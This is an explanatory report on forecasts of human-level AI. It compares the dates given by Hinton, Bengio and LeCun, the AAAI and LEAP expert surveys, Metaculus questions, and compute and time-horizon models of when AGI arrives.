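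Hinton also talks about how long governments have left to act, which is separate from his forecast for AGI. In September 2026, NDTV Profit reported that he had urged the US Congress to act before AI became harder to deal with. In an October interview, he said there might be only one or two years left to catch up on regulation and safety testing, according to Huxiu's *AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026). He wants AI companies to prove that their most advanced systems are safe before release, as drug companies must. Someone who expects superhuman AI in ten years could still think that governments have to start within two, because laws take years to write and enforce. Treating the one or two years as Hinton's date for AGI makes his forecast look years shorter than it is.

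### Bengio's range

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), Bengio gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, which he defined as AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. He had previously estimated 20 to 100 years. In his August post on the psychology of AI researchers, he gave the same 5 to 20 years for human-level AI, with 90% confidence, and described his earlier view as "decades to centuries".

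Hinton and Bengio both said "5 to 20 years" in 2023, but Bengio's claim was much stronger because he gave that range at least 90% probability. If he split the remaining probability evenly between earlier and later dates, he was at least 95% sure that human-level AI would arrive by 2043. Analytics India Magazine reported that Hinton once gave a 50% chance that AI would get smarter than us in the next 20 years. If Bengio's distribution was also log-normal, like the one Shane Legg published, his median estimate was √(5 × 20) = 10 years, about half of Hinton's.

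Bengio has described how ChatGPT changed his mind. He had read a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible* and understood the arguments about losing control of AI, but he thought they would matter only in the distant future. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how rarely it failed, and he concluded that the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected.

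GPT-4 then showed clear progress in what he calls system 2 abilities, meaning deliberate reasoning. His own papers had argued that such reasoning needed ingredients that AI systems still lacked, but he thought OpenAI had probably made this progress without any fundamental change in design, just with more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. He had also been working for more than two years on a new training method that might close the rest of the gap.

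This is a good reason to allow for earlier dates, but not to be so sure of them. We might expect a forecaster who has just been badly surprised to give a wider range than before, but Bengio narrowed his from 80 years to 15.

Bengio doesn't seem to have published a newer date for human-level AI, but in October 2025 he predicted that major risks from AI models could start to appear in five to ten years, or 2030–2035. He said people should prepare in case they came sooner, according to Fortune (2025). He could consistently expect these risks before human-level AI, because he argues in his FAQ that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being better than humans at everything.

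### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun's first objection is that text contains too little information about the world. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his estimate that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about as much through vision alone, at a little under two megabytes per second. Children learn how gravity works and how objects behave from what they see, long before they can read.

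Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, though. Consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, as LeCun admits, and people born blind grow up just as intelligent with far less visual data. The comparison shows that children learn differently from language models, but not that a model trained on text must stay below human level.

LeCun would build a different kind of system. In a talk in Paris, excerpted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he listed the parts he thinks are missing: a world model, which is an internal picture of how things work learned from sensory input such as video; a consistent memory; and the ability to plan actions toward a goal, possibly at several levels of detail. Russell also named such planning as a missing breakthrough.

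His proposed design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). According to the abstract of a JEPA software library on Mila's *Yann Lecun* page, these systems predict "in representation space rather than pixel space". A network *E* turns a few frames of video *x* into a short description *E*(*x*). A second network *P* predicts the description of the following frames *y*, given an action *a*. In the simplest version, training makes this error as small as possible:

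$$\bigl\|\,P(E(x),a)-E(y)\,\bigr\|^2$$

The system doesn't have to predict how every leaf on a tree will move, because *E* can leave the leaves out. *E* could also leave out everything, which would make the error zero and the system useless, so researchers have to add a term that prevents this. Once the world model works, a machine can plan by trying out actions in it and choosing the one with the best predicted result. A basic language model just writes one piece of text after another, although newer reasoning models compare alternatives in words.

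Some researchers who share LeCun's doubts about text don't think video is enough either. In the chapter on robots in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), they agree that text leaves out the common sense people take for granted. But they argue that a machine can't learn how to act by passively watching video, because it has to try things and see what happens.

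In 2025, LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). By April 2026, he was calling the idea behind hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in language models "complete BS" at a public event (Brown University, 2026). Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of an interview at Davos, gives a milder account, in which he treats language models as a stepping stone.

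He also has a financial interest in this view, since his new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. But he already held it at Meta, which was focusing on language models, and he says he left because of that difference in direction.

### How far apart the dates are

LeCun has seldom given a date for his own approach, but the dates he has given are fairly near. In an October 2024 talk reported by TechCrunch, he said that getting it to work would take years, if not a decade. He then said on social media that this did not really differ from Sam Altman's "few thousand days". He added that it could take much longer, because things in AI almost always do.

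| Forecast | Event | Wait | Calendar years | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | AI overtakes human intelligence | 5–20 years | 2028–2043 | Not much |
| Bengio, June 2023 | Superhuman AI | 5–20 years | 2028–2043 | 95% |
| Bengio, August 2023 | Human-level AI | 5–20 years | 2028–2043 | 90% |
| LeCun, October 2024 | Human-level AI by his own approach | Years, if not a decade | Up to about 2034 | Could be much later |
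| Hinton, November 2026 | AI smarter than humans | 3–10 years | 2029–2036 | Not stated |

LeCun's forecast of up to a decade falls inside both Hinton's and Bengio's ranges. It is also close to the 2033 median that a log-normal curve gives for Bengio, so in 2024 LeCun may have been nearer to Bengio than Hinton was. 80,000 Hours similarly observes that many skeptics now concede AGI could arrive within 20 years. But LeCun gives more weight to a long delay, and his forecast is conditional on researchers adopting his approach and on that approach working.

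Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree mainly about what will work and what to do in the meantime. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio mentions many debates with his friend LeCun. His August 2023 post gives an example that helps explain them, again from the history of the nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio is most concerned with dates he can't rule out, while LeCun mostly talks about what he thinks will happen, so they could disagree even if they assigned the same probabilities.

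Bengio also suspects psychological causes, including in himself. Researchers find it painful to accept that their life's work may be dangerous, and people who have taken a strong position in public find it hard to give up. This could explain both why LeCun hasn't changed his view and why Bengio and Hinton haven't returned to their earlier ones.

### Whether current methods are enough

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) defines current methods as known techniques with no "qualitatively new ideas". The definition is deliberately loose, and much of the dispute depends on it. At one extreme, some researchers think a single model will reach AGI if companies make it large enough. *Position* (2026) quotes the DeepMind team behind Gato to this effect. It also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author, who wrote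 in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. The paper itself takes a middle position, that scaling works but brings smaller and smaller gains, so developers should build agents around the models as a path to AGI. LeCun, at the other extreme, wants a different kind of model.

Where somebody stands on this question doesn't determine their timeline. Let *p* be the probability that current methods are enough, *a* the chance of AGI by 2035 if they are, and *b* the chance of AGI by 2035 if new ideas are needed. Then

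$$P(\text{AGI by 2035}) = p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

| Invented forecaster | *p* | *a* | *b* | AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts scaling, expects new ideas soon | 20% | 80% | 50% | 56% |
| Doubts scaling, expects new ideas late | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| Trusts scaling, expects new ideas late | 60% | 80% | 10% | 52% |

The first forecaster doubts scaling but still expects AGI slightly sooner than the third, who trusts it. In his FAQ, Bengio took almost exactly the same position as the first forecaster. He agreed that fundamental pieces were missing and that there might be another mountain behind the one researchers were climbing. But people were already working on all the open problems he knew of, with billions of dollars in funding, and he asked, "What if they pan out in the next few years?"

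Nobody knows how fast new ideas will come, but the history of attention gives some indication of how long they take to matter. Bengio's group worked on attention, a way for a network to focus on the relevant parts of its input, around 2014. Researchers at Google used it to build the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT followed in 2022, eight years after the original work. LeCun set out his JEPA plan in 2022, so with the same delay it would have a comparable effect in 2030. More money and talent are available now, which could shorten the delay, but most ideas never lead to anything like ChatGPT.

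Experts have also been wrong about which ideas were necessary. Hinton said in an interview with Valence that neural networks succeeded mainly because of scale. He said that decades ago, claiming their networks only needed to be a million times bigger would have sounded like "a pathetic excuse", but it was true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2009 that superhuman AI might plausibly take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI*, he writes that his mistake was to demand evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change. Replying to his post, the learning theorist Misha Belkin wrote that theory in 2010 seemed to rule out such progress with any foreseeable method.

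These accounts describe one great success in hindsight. Researchers in the 1960s also expected existing methods to go much further than they did. The success of scaling so far is a reason to take it seriously, but it can't show that the remaining obstacles are like the ones scaling has already overcome.

### The AAAI survey

The best-known figure on this dispute comes from the AAAI report, for which the association surveyed its community. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of the 475 people who responded to the survey, about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America. A panel of 24 experienced researchers, including Russell, wrote the report between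 summer 2024 and spring 2025. It covers 17 topics in AI, and Bengio and Norvig were extra contributors to the chapter on AGI.

The question was broader than that headline because it covered all current approaches, not just language models. TechSpot described it as a question about adding computing power and data to current models. Respondents who expected AGI from today's methods plus a few modest improvements could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

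The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% chose robots and 55% chose reasoning. If a similar share chose AGI, the figure is based on the answers of roughly 150 to 260 people, who had chosen both to take the survey and to answer questions about AGI.

The survey supports LeCun less than it seems to. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and logical rules. LeCun's world models are neural networks, so many respondents probably share his doubts about scaling but not his solution.

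This question also did not ask for a date. Respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey, who answered while the AAAI panel was at work, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough. But if AI researchers in general doubt scaling as much as the AAAI respondents do, many of them must expect the missing ideas within two decades.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

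LeCun's case is weakest if he is taken to mean that systems built on language models can't plan. By April 2026, the best system could usually complete hour-and-a-half software tasks, which require keeping track of a goal through many steps and correcting mistakes. The mathematical results that Russell cited, if they hold up, also count against the claim, because they came from a system that had not learned about gravity from video.

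LeCun could reply that code and mathematics are unusually easy to check, so success there is weak evidence of how AI would perform in a kitchen or a factory. He could also say that these systems are no longer just scaled-up language models, because developers have added training by trial and error, tools, and long chains of reasoning. Both replies are fair, but the second makes his claim hard to test. If every addition counts as a new idea, he could be right that scaling alone won't produce human-level AI even if companies build it by steadily extending their current systems.

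In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio suggested that superhuman AI might come from training existing generative models to reason, plan and stay coherent, which is roughly the direction developers took with reasoning models. But in early 2025, the AAAI panel still found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a humanlike memory for events. LeCun lists similar gaps. The ability of AI systems to complete longer software tasks suggests progress on planning, but a system can get better at these tasks without learning anything lasting from its work.

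In the October interview, Hinton described using GPT for his own research. He discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with it, and within minutes it had designed an experiment, run the code and reported the results, work that used to take about a week. According to Huxiu, he still needed his decades of experience to choose the problem and judge what the results meant. The episode is consistent with both Hinton's view that the machines are getting close and LeCun's view that something is missing.

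LeCun's alternative has less evidence behind it. He says AMI's video models can already detect physically impossible events, which would be a sign of common sense about the physical world. But this is the developer's own account, and detecting an impossible event is much easier than planning a way around a real obstacle.

None of these results settles the dates. Human-level AI in 2027 would surprise Bengio as well as LeCun, since Bengio's 2023 interval gave such an early arrival a probability of at most about 5%. If it still hasn't arrived in 2044, Bengio will have been the most clearly wrong. If it arrives between those years, the date alone won't show which of the three understood the problem best, and people will have to look at how the machine learned.

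## The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks several hundred people forecasting questions about AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Each question has rules for deciding the answer, so the institute can later check which panelists were right, which is rarely possible with the remarks Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have made in interviews.

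### The panelists

The institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. As Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it invited highly cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated conference papers, leading economists, employees of AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. Panelists could also recommend other people. In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three monthly surveys, or waves: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics.

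The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

Experts receive $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

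Only about 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists joined the panel, a response rate of 7% if the institute invited everyone. That is lower than the response rates in the AI Impacts surveys, though joining a panel for years is a bigger commitment than answering a survey once.

Those who joined also differed from those on the original lists. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members worry a good deal about AI risk, made up 14% of the original lists but 28% of first-wave respondents. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the lists but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, counting each lab employee about twice, and the results hardly changed. This makes a large bias less likely, but weighting can't correct for any difference in views between the lab employees who joined and those who declined.

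### Comparing the groups

Murphy and colleagues compare the groups' medians, and also how often a random member of one group gives a higher forecast than a random member of another. For an expert's forecast *X* and a member of the public's forecast *Y*, they calculate

$$\delta = P(X>Y)-P(X<Y)$$

Across the questions where a higher number clearly means more AI progress, δ was 0.16. Assuming no ties, the expert gave the higher forecast in 58% of expert-public pairs and the lower one in 42%. So experts generally expect more progress than the public, but the two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal.

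Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and so did the four kinds of experts, even though people in industry might be expected to be more optimistic than economists. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to show much about opinion inside the companies whose heads give the shortest timelines.

Most of the disagreement is therefore between individuals in the same line of work. Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the overall spread comes from disagreement and how much from each expert's own doubt. If expert *i* has a probability distribution for some quantity *X*, the total variance is

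$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid i)]}_{\text{doubt within each expert}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(E[X\mid i])}_{\text{disagreement between experts}}$$

Experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for 49% of the spread, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%. If all the experts had the same central forecast, about half of the spread would remain.

### Why the institute asks the same people again

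When two surveys with different respondents give different dates, it is hard to tell whether anyone changed their mind. Sarma and colleagues think a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, may help separate real updating from noise. They leave open whether the earlier dates in recent surveys come from evidence or from the old habit of putting AGI 15 to 25 years away. A panel could settle this, because people with that habit would keep moving their date later as the years passed.

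In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time, in its eighth wave. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked in summer 2025 how much AI would affect society by 2040. On the scale it used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, like the credit card, level 8 is one of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, like agriculture. According to the institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

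Individuals' answers changed more than these averages suggest. While 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. Surveying different people each time would have shown only the small rise in the average, which could have been due to chance.

A weakness of panels is that members drop out. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by another 4% in the third. If skeptics leave sooner than enthusiasts, the average forecast will shift even if nobody changes their mind.

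### AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100

The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and also asked about AGI. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and said when they expected this to happen if it does.

The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, compared with how well people did them in 2025. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. (A footnote to the institute's announcement instead describes a system that beats "the top human performance" on most such tasks, which is a higher standard of skill.)

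The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 accounts for the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive before 2100 or that most of the panel won't recognize it.

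| Date | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate because the figures are medians of the panelists' answers. If the panelists who doubt that AGI will come this century also gave the latest dates, the correct year could be different. Readers can easily mistake 2050 for the unconditional median, because the institute's heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without the condition.

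The definition also helps explain why the date is so late, because a system that could do every office job except one would not qualify. Scott Alexander's median of 2034 is for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, so part of the 16-year gap between his date and the median LEAP expert's may come from the different definitions.

It is harder to explain why LEAP's date is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence, even though high-level machine intelligence must also do physical work. One possible reason is that LEAP's definition mentions occupations. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys also gave much later dates when asked about occupations.

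### A share of the panel reported as a probability

In the first LEAP report, published in November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The average expert gave a 28% chance of "slow" progress, in which AI is a useful assistant. A "moderate" scenario fell between the two.

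But the survey asked the experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. It did not ask them for the chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

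A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Similarly, a panelist could be certain that progress will fall between moderate and rapid, and therefore expect the panel to split evenly between the two.

Let *p* be the chance that a panelist gives to rapid progress. Let *a* be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid, and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if it wasn't. The share the panelist should expect is

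$$s = p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

In titotal's example, the panel has 57 members and a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 49 members would choose "rapid" if it happened and 13 would choose it if it didn't. She should therefore expect 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 members, to choose it, which is 37% of the panel. (titotal gives 20 members and 35%, slightly less than these inputs produce.) Her answer should be 23% if the question asks how likely rapid progress is, and 37% if it asks what share of the panel will choose "rapid".

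This is the best answer because the institute scores the question by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average outcome. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 13 members, the more likely of the two outcomes.

One can also start from the published 23% and ask what the panelist believed:

$$p=\frac{0.23-b}{a-b}$$

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing it if it doesn't | Chance of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
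|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% | 23% | about 0% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The two numbers are the same if the panelist trusts the panel completely. Otherwise, an answer of 23% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is practically impossible or from someone who gives it a one-in-three chance. The third row uses titotal's assumptions about the panel.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Two of the researchers, Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger, defended the design. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, so the institute couldn't score a direct question about it but can count panelists' votes. Karger added that some panelists might choose "rapid" whatever happened, and that it is still useful to hear what they expect their colleagues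 to say. He also pointed out that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agrees that the error doesn't invalidate them.

But correcting the text doesn't show what the panelists meant. The description of the scenarios was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. If everyone had misread it as asking for a probability, the original 23% would be right. More likely, only some did, and the average mixes answers to two different questions. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that the institute can score.

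Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, and panelists had no option for less progress. They only had to choose the closest match, so a pessimist could still choose "slow", but calling such robots slow progress may have made the faster scenarios seem more plausible.

The AGI question from spring 2026 has a milder form of the same problem. It asks for a probability, but of a majority vote, so panelists had to allow for the panel being wrong. This probably matters little for the 80%, since most experts would surely notice by 2100 if machines could do every office job. It could matter more for the date, because the panel might take years to agree that machines could do the last few occupations. There also won't be a panel to vote in 2050 unless the institute extends LEAP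 far beyond its planned three years.

Good Judgment, the company that supplied LEAP's superforecasters, has also criticized the institute's summaries. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it complains that a blog post on the fifth wave left out nuance from the full report. LEAP asked in that wave when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark, and Good Judgment has a business interest in the answer.

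### Two dates on Metaculus

The prediction site Metaculus lists tests that an AI has to pass instead of relying on panel votes. In late July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
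| Knowledge or reasoning | 90% on sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad exam |
| Technical skill | A 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems right on the first attempt |
| Acting in a world | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car from instructions, with suitable robotic hardware |

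In both cases, a single system has to pass every test. The model car is probably the main reason for the four-year gap, since the other three tests for the "first general AI system" don't require a body.

The weaker question also requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Language models trained on much of the internet have presumably been trained on far more. An AI could therefore be good enough years before anyone builds a version that qualifies, so the 2028 date is partly a forecast of when someone will decide to build one.

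Longterm Wiki, a reference site, notes that Metaculus users have moved their AGI dates earlier as AI improved. Their forecast of 2032 is 18 years before the LEAP experts' 2050, but the two forecasts define AGI very differently. A machine that passes the Metaculus tests might still be a poor lawyer or architect, while LEAP's AGI has to be an excellent one but doesn't have to do physical work. The forecasters differ as well, because anyone can join Metaculus and users choose which questions to answer. The institute could find out how much of the gap comes from the definition by asking its own panel the Metaculus question.

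### How LEAP's short-range forecasts have fared

The experts' forecasts of test results have so far been too low. In the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably substantially underestimating AI progress.

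A reader's comment below that post makes the miss look smaller. The set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% was five problems and the median forecast of 14% was about two. At the time of the survey, no model had solved more than one, but together the best models had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the number that AI systems had solved as a group.

The eighth wave's forecast that the best AI would manage software tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026 also soon looked cautious. On May 8, while panelists were still answering, the testing organization METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3 hours and 6 minutes at the same 80% success rate. The best result when the survey opened was an hour and a half. Mythos already exceeded the public's forecast of three hours for December and was close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters'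 3.5.

The same experts' median forecast for eight-hour tasks was 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. Even if they meant January 2030, each doubling would take more than two and a half years, although the record had just doubled within a single survey.

The panel's largest apparent miss is on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In summer 2025, the best AI solved 19% of the benchmark's three ordinary levels, and the median expert expected that figure to reach 75% by the end of 2030. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a fourth, harder level, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

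That doesn't officially settle the forecast, which concerns the original three levels. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that it had corrected errors in 42% of the problems. LEAP's rules still require testing on the April 2025 version. If many of the original answers were wrong, even a perfect mathematician might score less than 75%. The experts' forecast could then be counted as correct even though they badly underestimated the AI systems.

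### Whether the AGI date is too late

The experts' early underestimates don't show that their AGI date is too late as well, because the forecasts that can be checked early are not a fair sample. If someone predicts a score of 75% by 2030, a higher score in any earlier year shows that the forecast was too low, but nobody can call it too high until 2030 is over. Among long-range forecasts checked in 2026, nearly all the clear failures will therefore be underestimates, even if the panel is right on average. The forecasts for the end of 2026 will be a better test, and there the experts already look too cautious.

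Even if the experts' benchmark forecasts are biased, that bias doesn't determine how far to move their AGI date. They expected AI to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro about five years later than it did. If all their forecasts are five years too late, their AGI date moves from 2050 to 2045. If they instead overestimate every wait by the same factor, AGI should arrive almost immediately, which is absurd.

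Progress on benchmarks is also the easiest kind to make. Developers can train models on similar problems and check the answers automatically, whereas AGI as LEAP defines it has to do the work of lawyers, architects and managers, much of which nobody can score. An expert could raise every benchmark forecast and still expect that AI won't be able to do the last of these occupations until the middle of the century.

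The superforecasters do not seem to base their AGI date mainly on near-term progress. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than the experts do, but they expect AGI only three years earlier. If near-term progress were the main basis for their AGI date, the difference would probably be larger.

The benchmark results are still a reason to move the date somewhat earlier. AI can't do whole occupations until it can do office tasks well, and the experts underestimated progress on the tasks they could most easily have looked up. The institute plans to identify the panelists who forecast the benchmarks most accurately and see what they believe about other topics. If they expect AGI much sooner than their colleagues, the case against 2050 will be considerably stronger.

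## Forecasts calculated from explicit models

The LEAP panelists could answer 2050 without showing how they got there, but someone who builds a model has to write down the assumptions that lead from today's AI to the date. In most models of AI timelines, the forecaster picks something that grows, such as computing power, estimates how much of it human-level AI requires, and calculates when the growth will reach that amount.

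### Biological anchors

Early forecasters used the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. In 1988, Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. He later moved the date to 2040. As the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated in her 2020 report on biological anchors how much computation it would take to train a brain-like system, which is far more than it takes to run one. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

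She also estimated how much computation a developer could afford at date *t*:

$$C(t)=S(t)\times H(t)\times A(t)$$

*S* is the money available for one training run, *H* is the number of operations a dollar buys, and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. A new algorithm that needs half the computation for the same result counts as a doubling of computation, so forecasters call their product "effective compute". Cotra's median estimate for the year *C*(*t*) would reach the requirement was 2050.

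Nobody knows the compute requirement to within a factor of a thousand, but an error that large moves the date by only six years if effective compute grows tenfold every two years, and by three if it grows tenfold every year. The growth rate matters at least as much as the brain-based estimate of the requirement, and the early models got it wrong. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which took its requirement from Cotra's method, gave 2040 when he built it. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updating the model moves its date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

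In 2021, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He cited Moravec's forecast of 2010 as a warning. A year later, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now had a lower bar in mind for transformative AI. The AI Futures Project, by contrast with Yudkowsky, thinks the method has a surprisingly good record, citing Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and Kurzweil's and Legg's dates are still two or three years away.

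### From a time horizon to an automated coder

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland replaced the brain with a test of what AI systems can already do. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks and then has AI agents try the same tasks. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance that an AI completes a task of length *L* is

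$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(L/H)^{\beta}}$$

where *H* is the 50% time horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls off. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, so it is always shorter.

The AI Futures Project uses the horizon to forecast when its main milestone, the automated coder, will arrive. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People could still be better at parts of the job, since the company only has to prefer AI alone to engineers alone. An automated coder is not yet AGI, for which the group has a separate milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

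To get a date, Kokotajlo and Lifland each extend METR's trend and guess the horizon at which an AI could replace the coding staff. This guess has to allow for the difference between METR's tasks, which must be scorable, and real engineering work, which involves vague requests, old code and colleagues who change their minds. Kokotajlo therefore used to require an 80% horizon of three years, although few programmers work on anything for that long without help.

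They then adjust the growth rate, which could fall if chips, money or electricity run short, or rise if AI helps with AI research. They give each uncertain quantity a range, run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and count how many runs reach the milestone by each year. This produces the cumulative curve *F*(*t*) from the first section. They admit that only some of the values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

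### Seven doublings

The core of the calculation fits on the back of an envelope. METR's measurement for Anthropic's Mythos preview, released in April 2026, was a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A work-year is about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2\frac{2000}{16}\approx 7$$

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of four months. The table's last column repeats the calculation at 80% success, where Mythos has a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes and a work-year is 9.3 doublings away.

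| Doubling time | One work-year at 50% success | One work-year at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months (December 2027) | 27 months (July 2028) |
| Four months | 28 months (August 2028) | 37 months (May 2029) |
| 196 days | 45 months (January 2030) | 60 months (April 2031) |

Requiring three work-years instead of one adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month rate. Kokotajlo once asked whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. A 100-year horizon is 1,200 times as long, but reaching it takes only about ten more doublings, or less than three and a half years. As with the brain, growth is exponential, so even a huge disagreement about the requirement changes the forecast by fairly few years.

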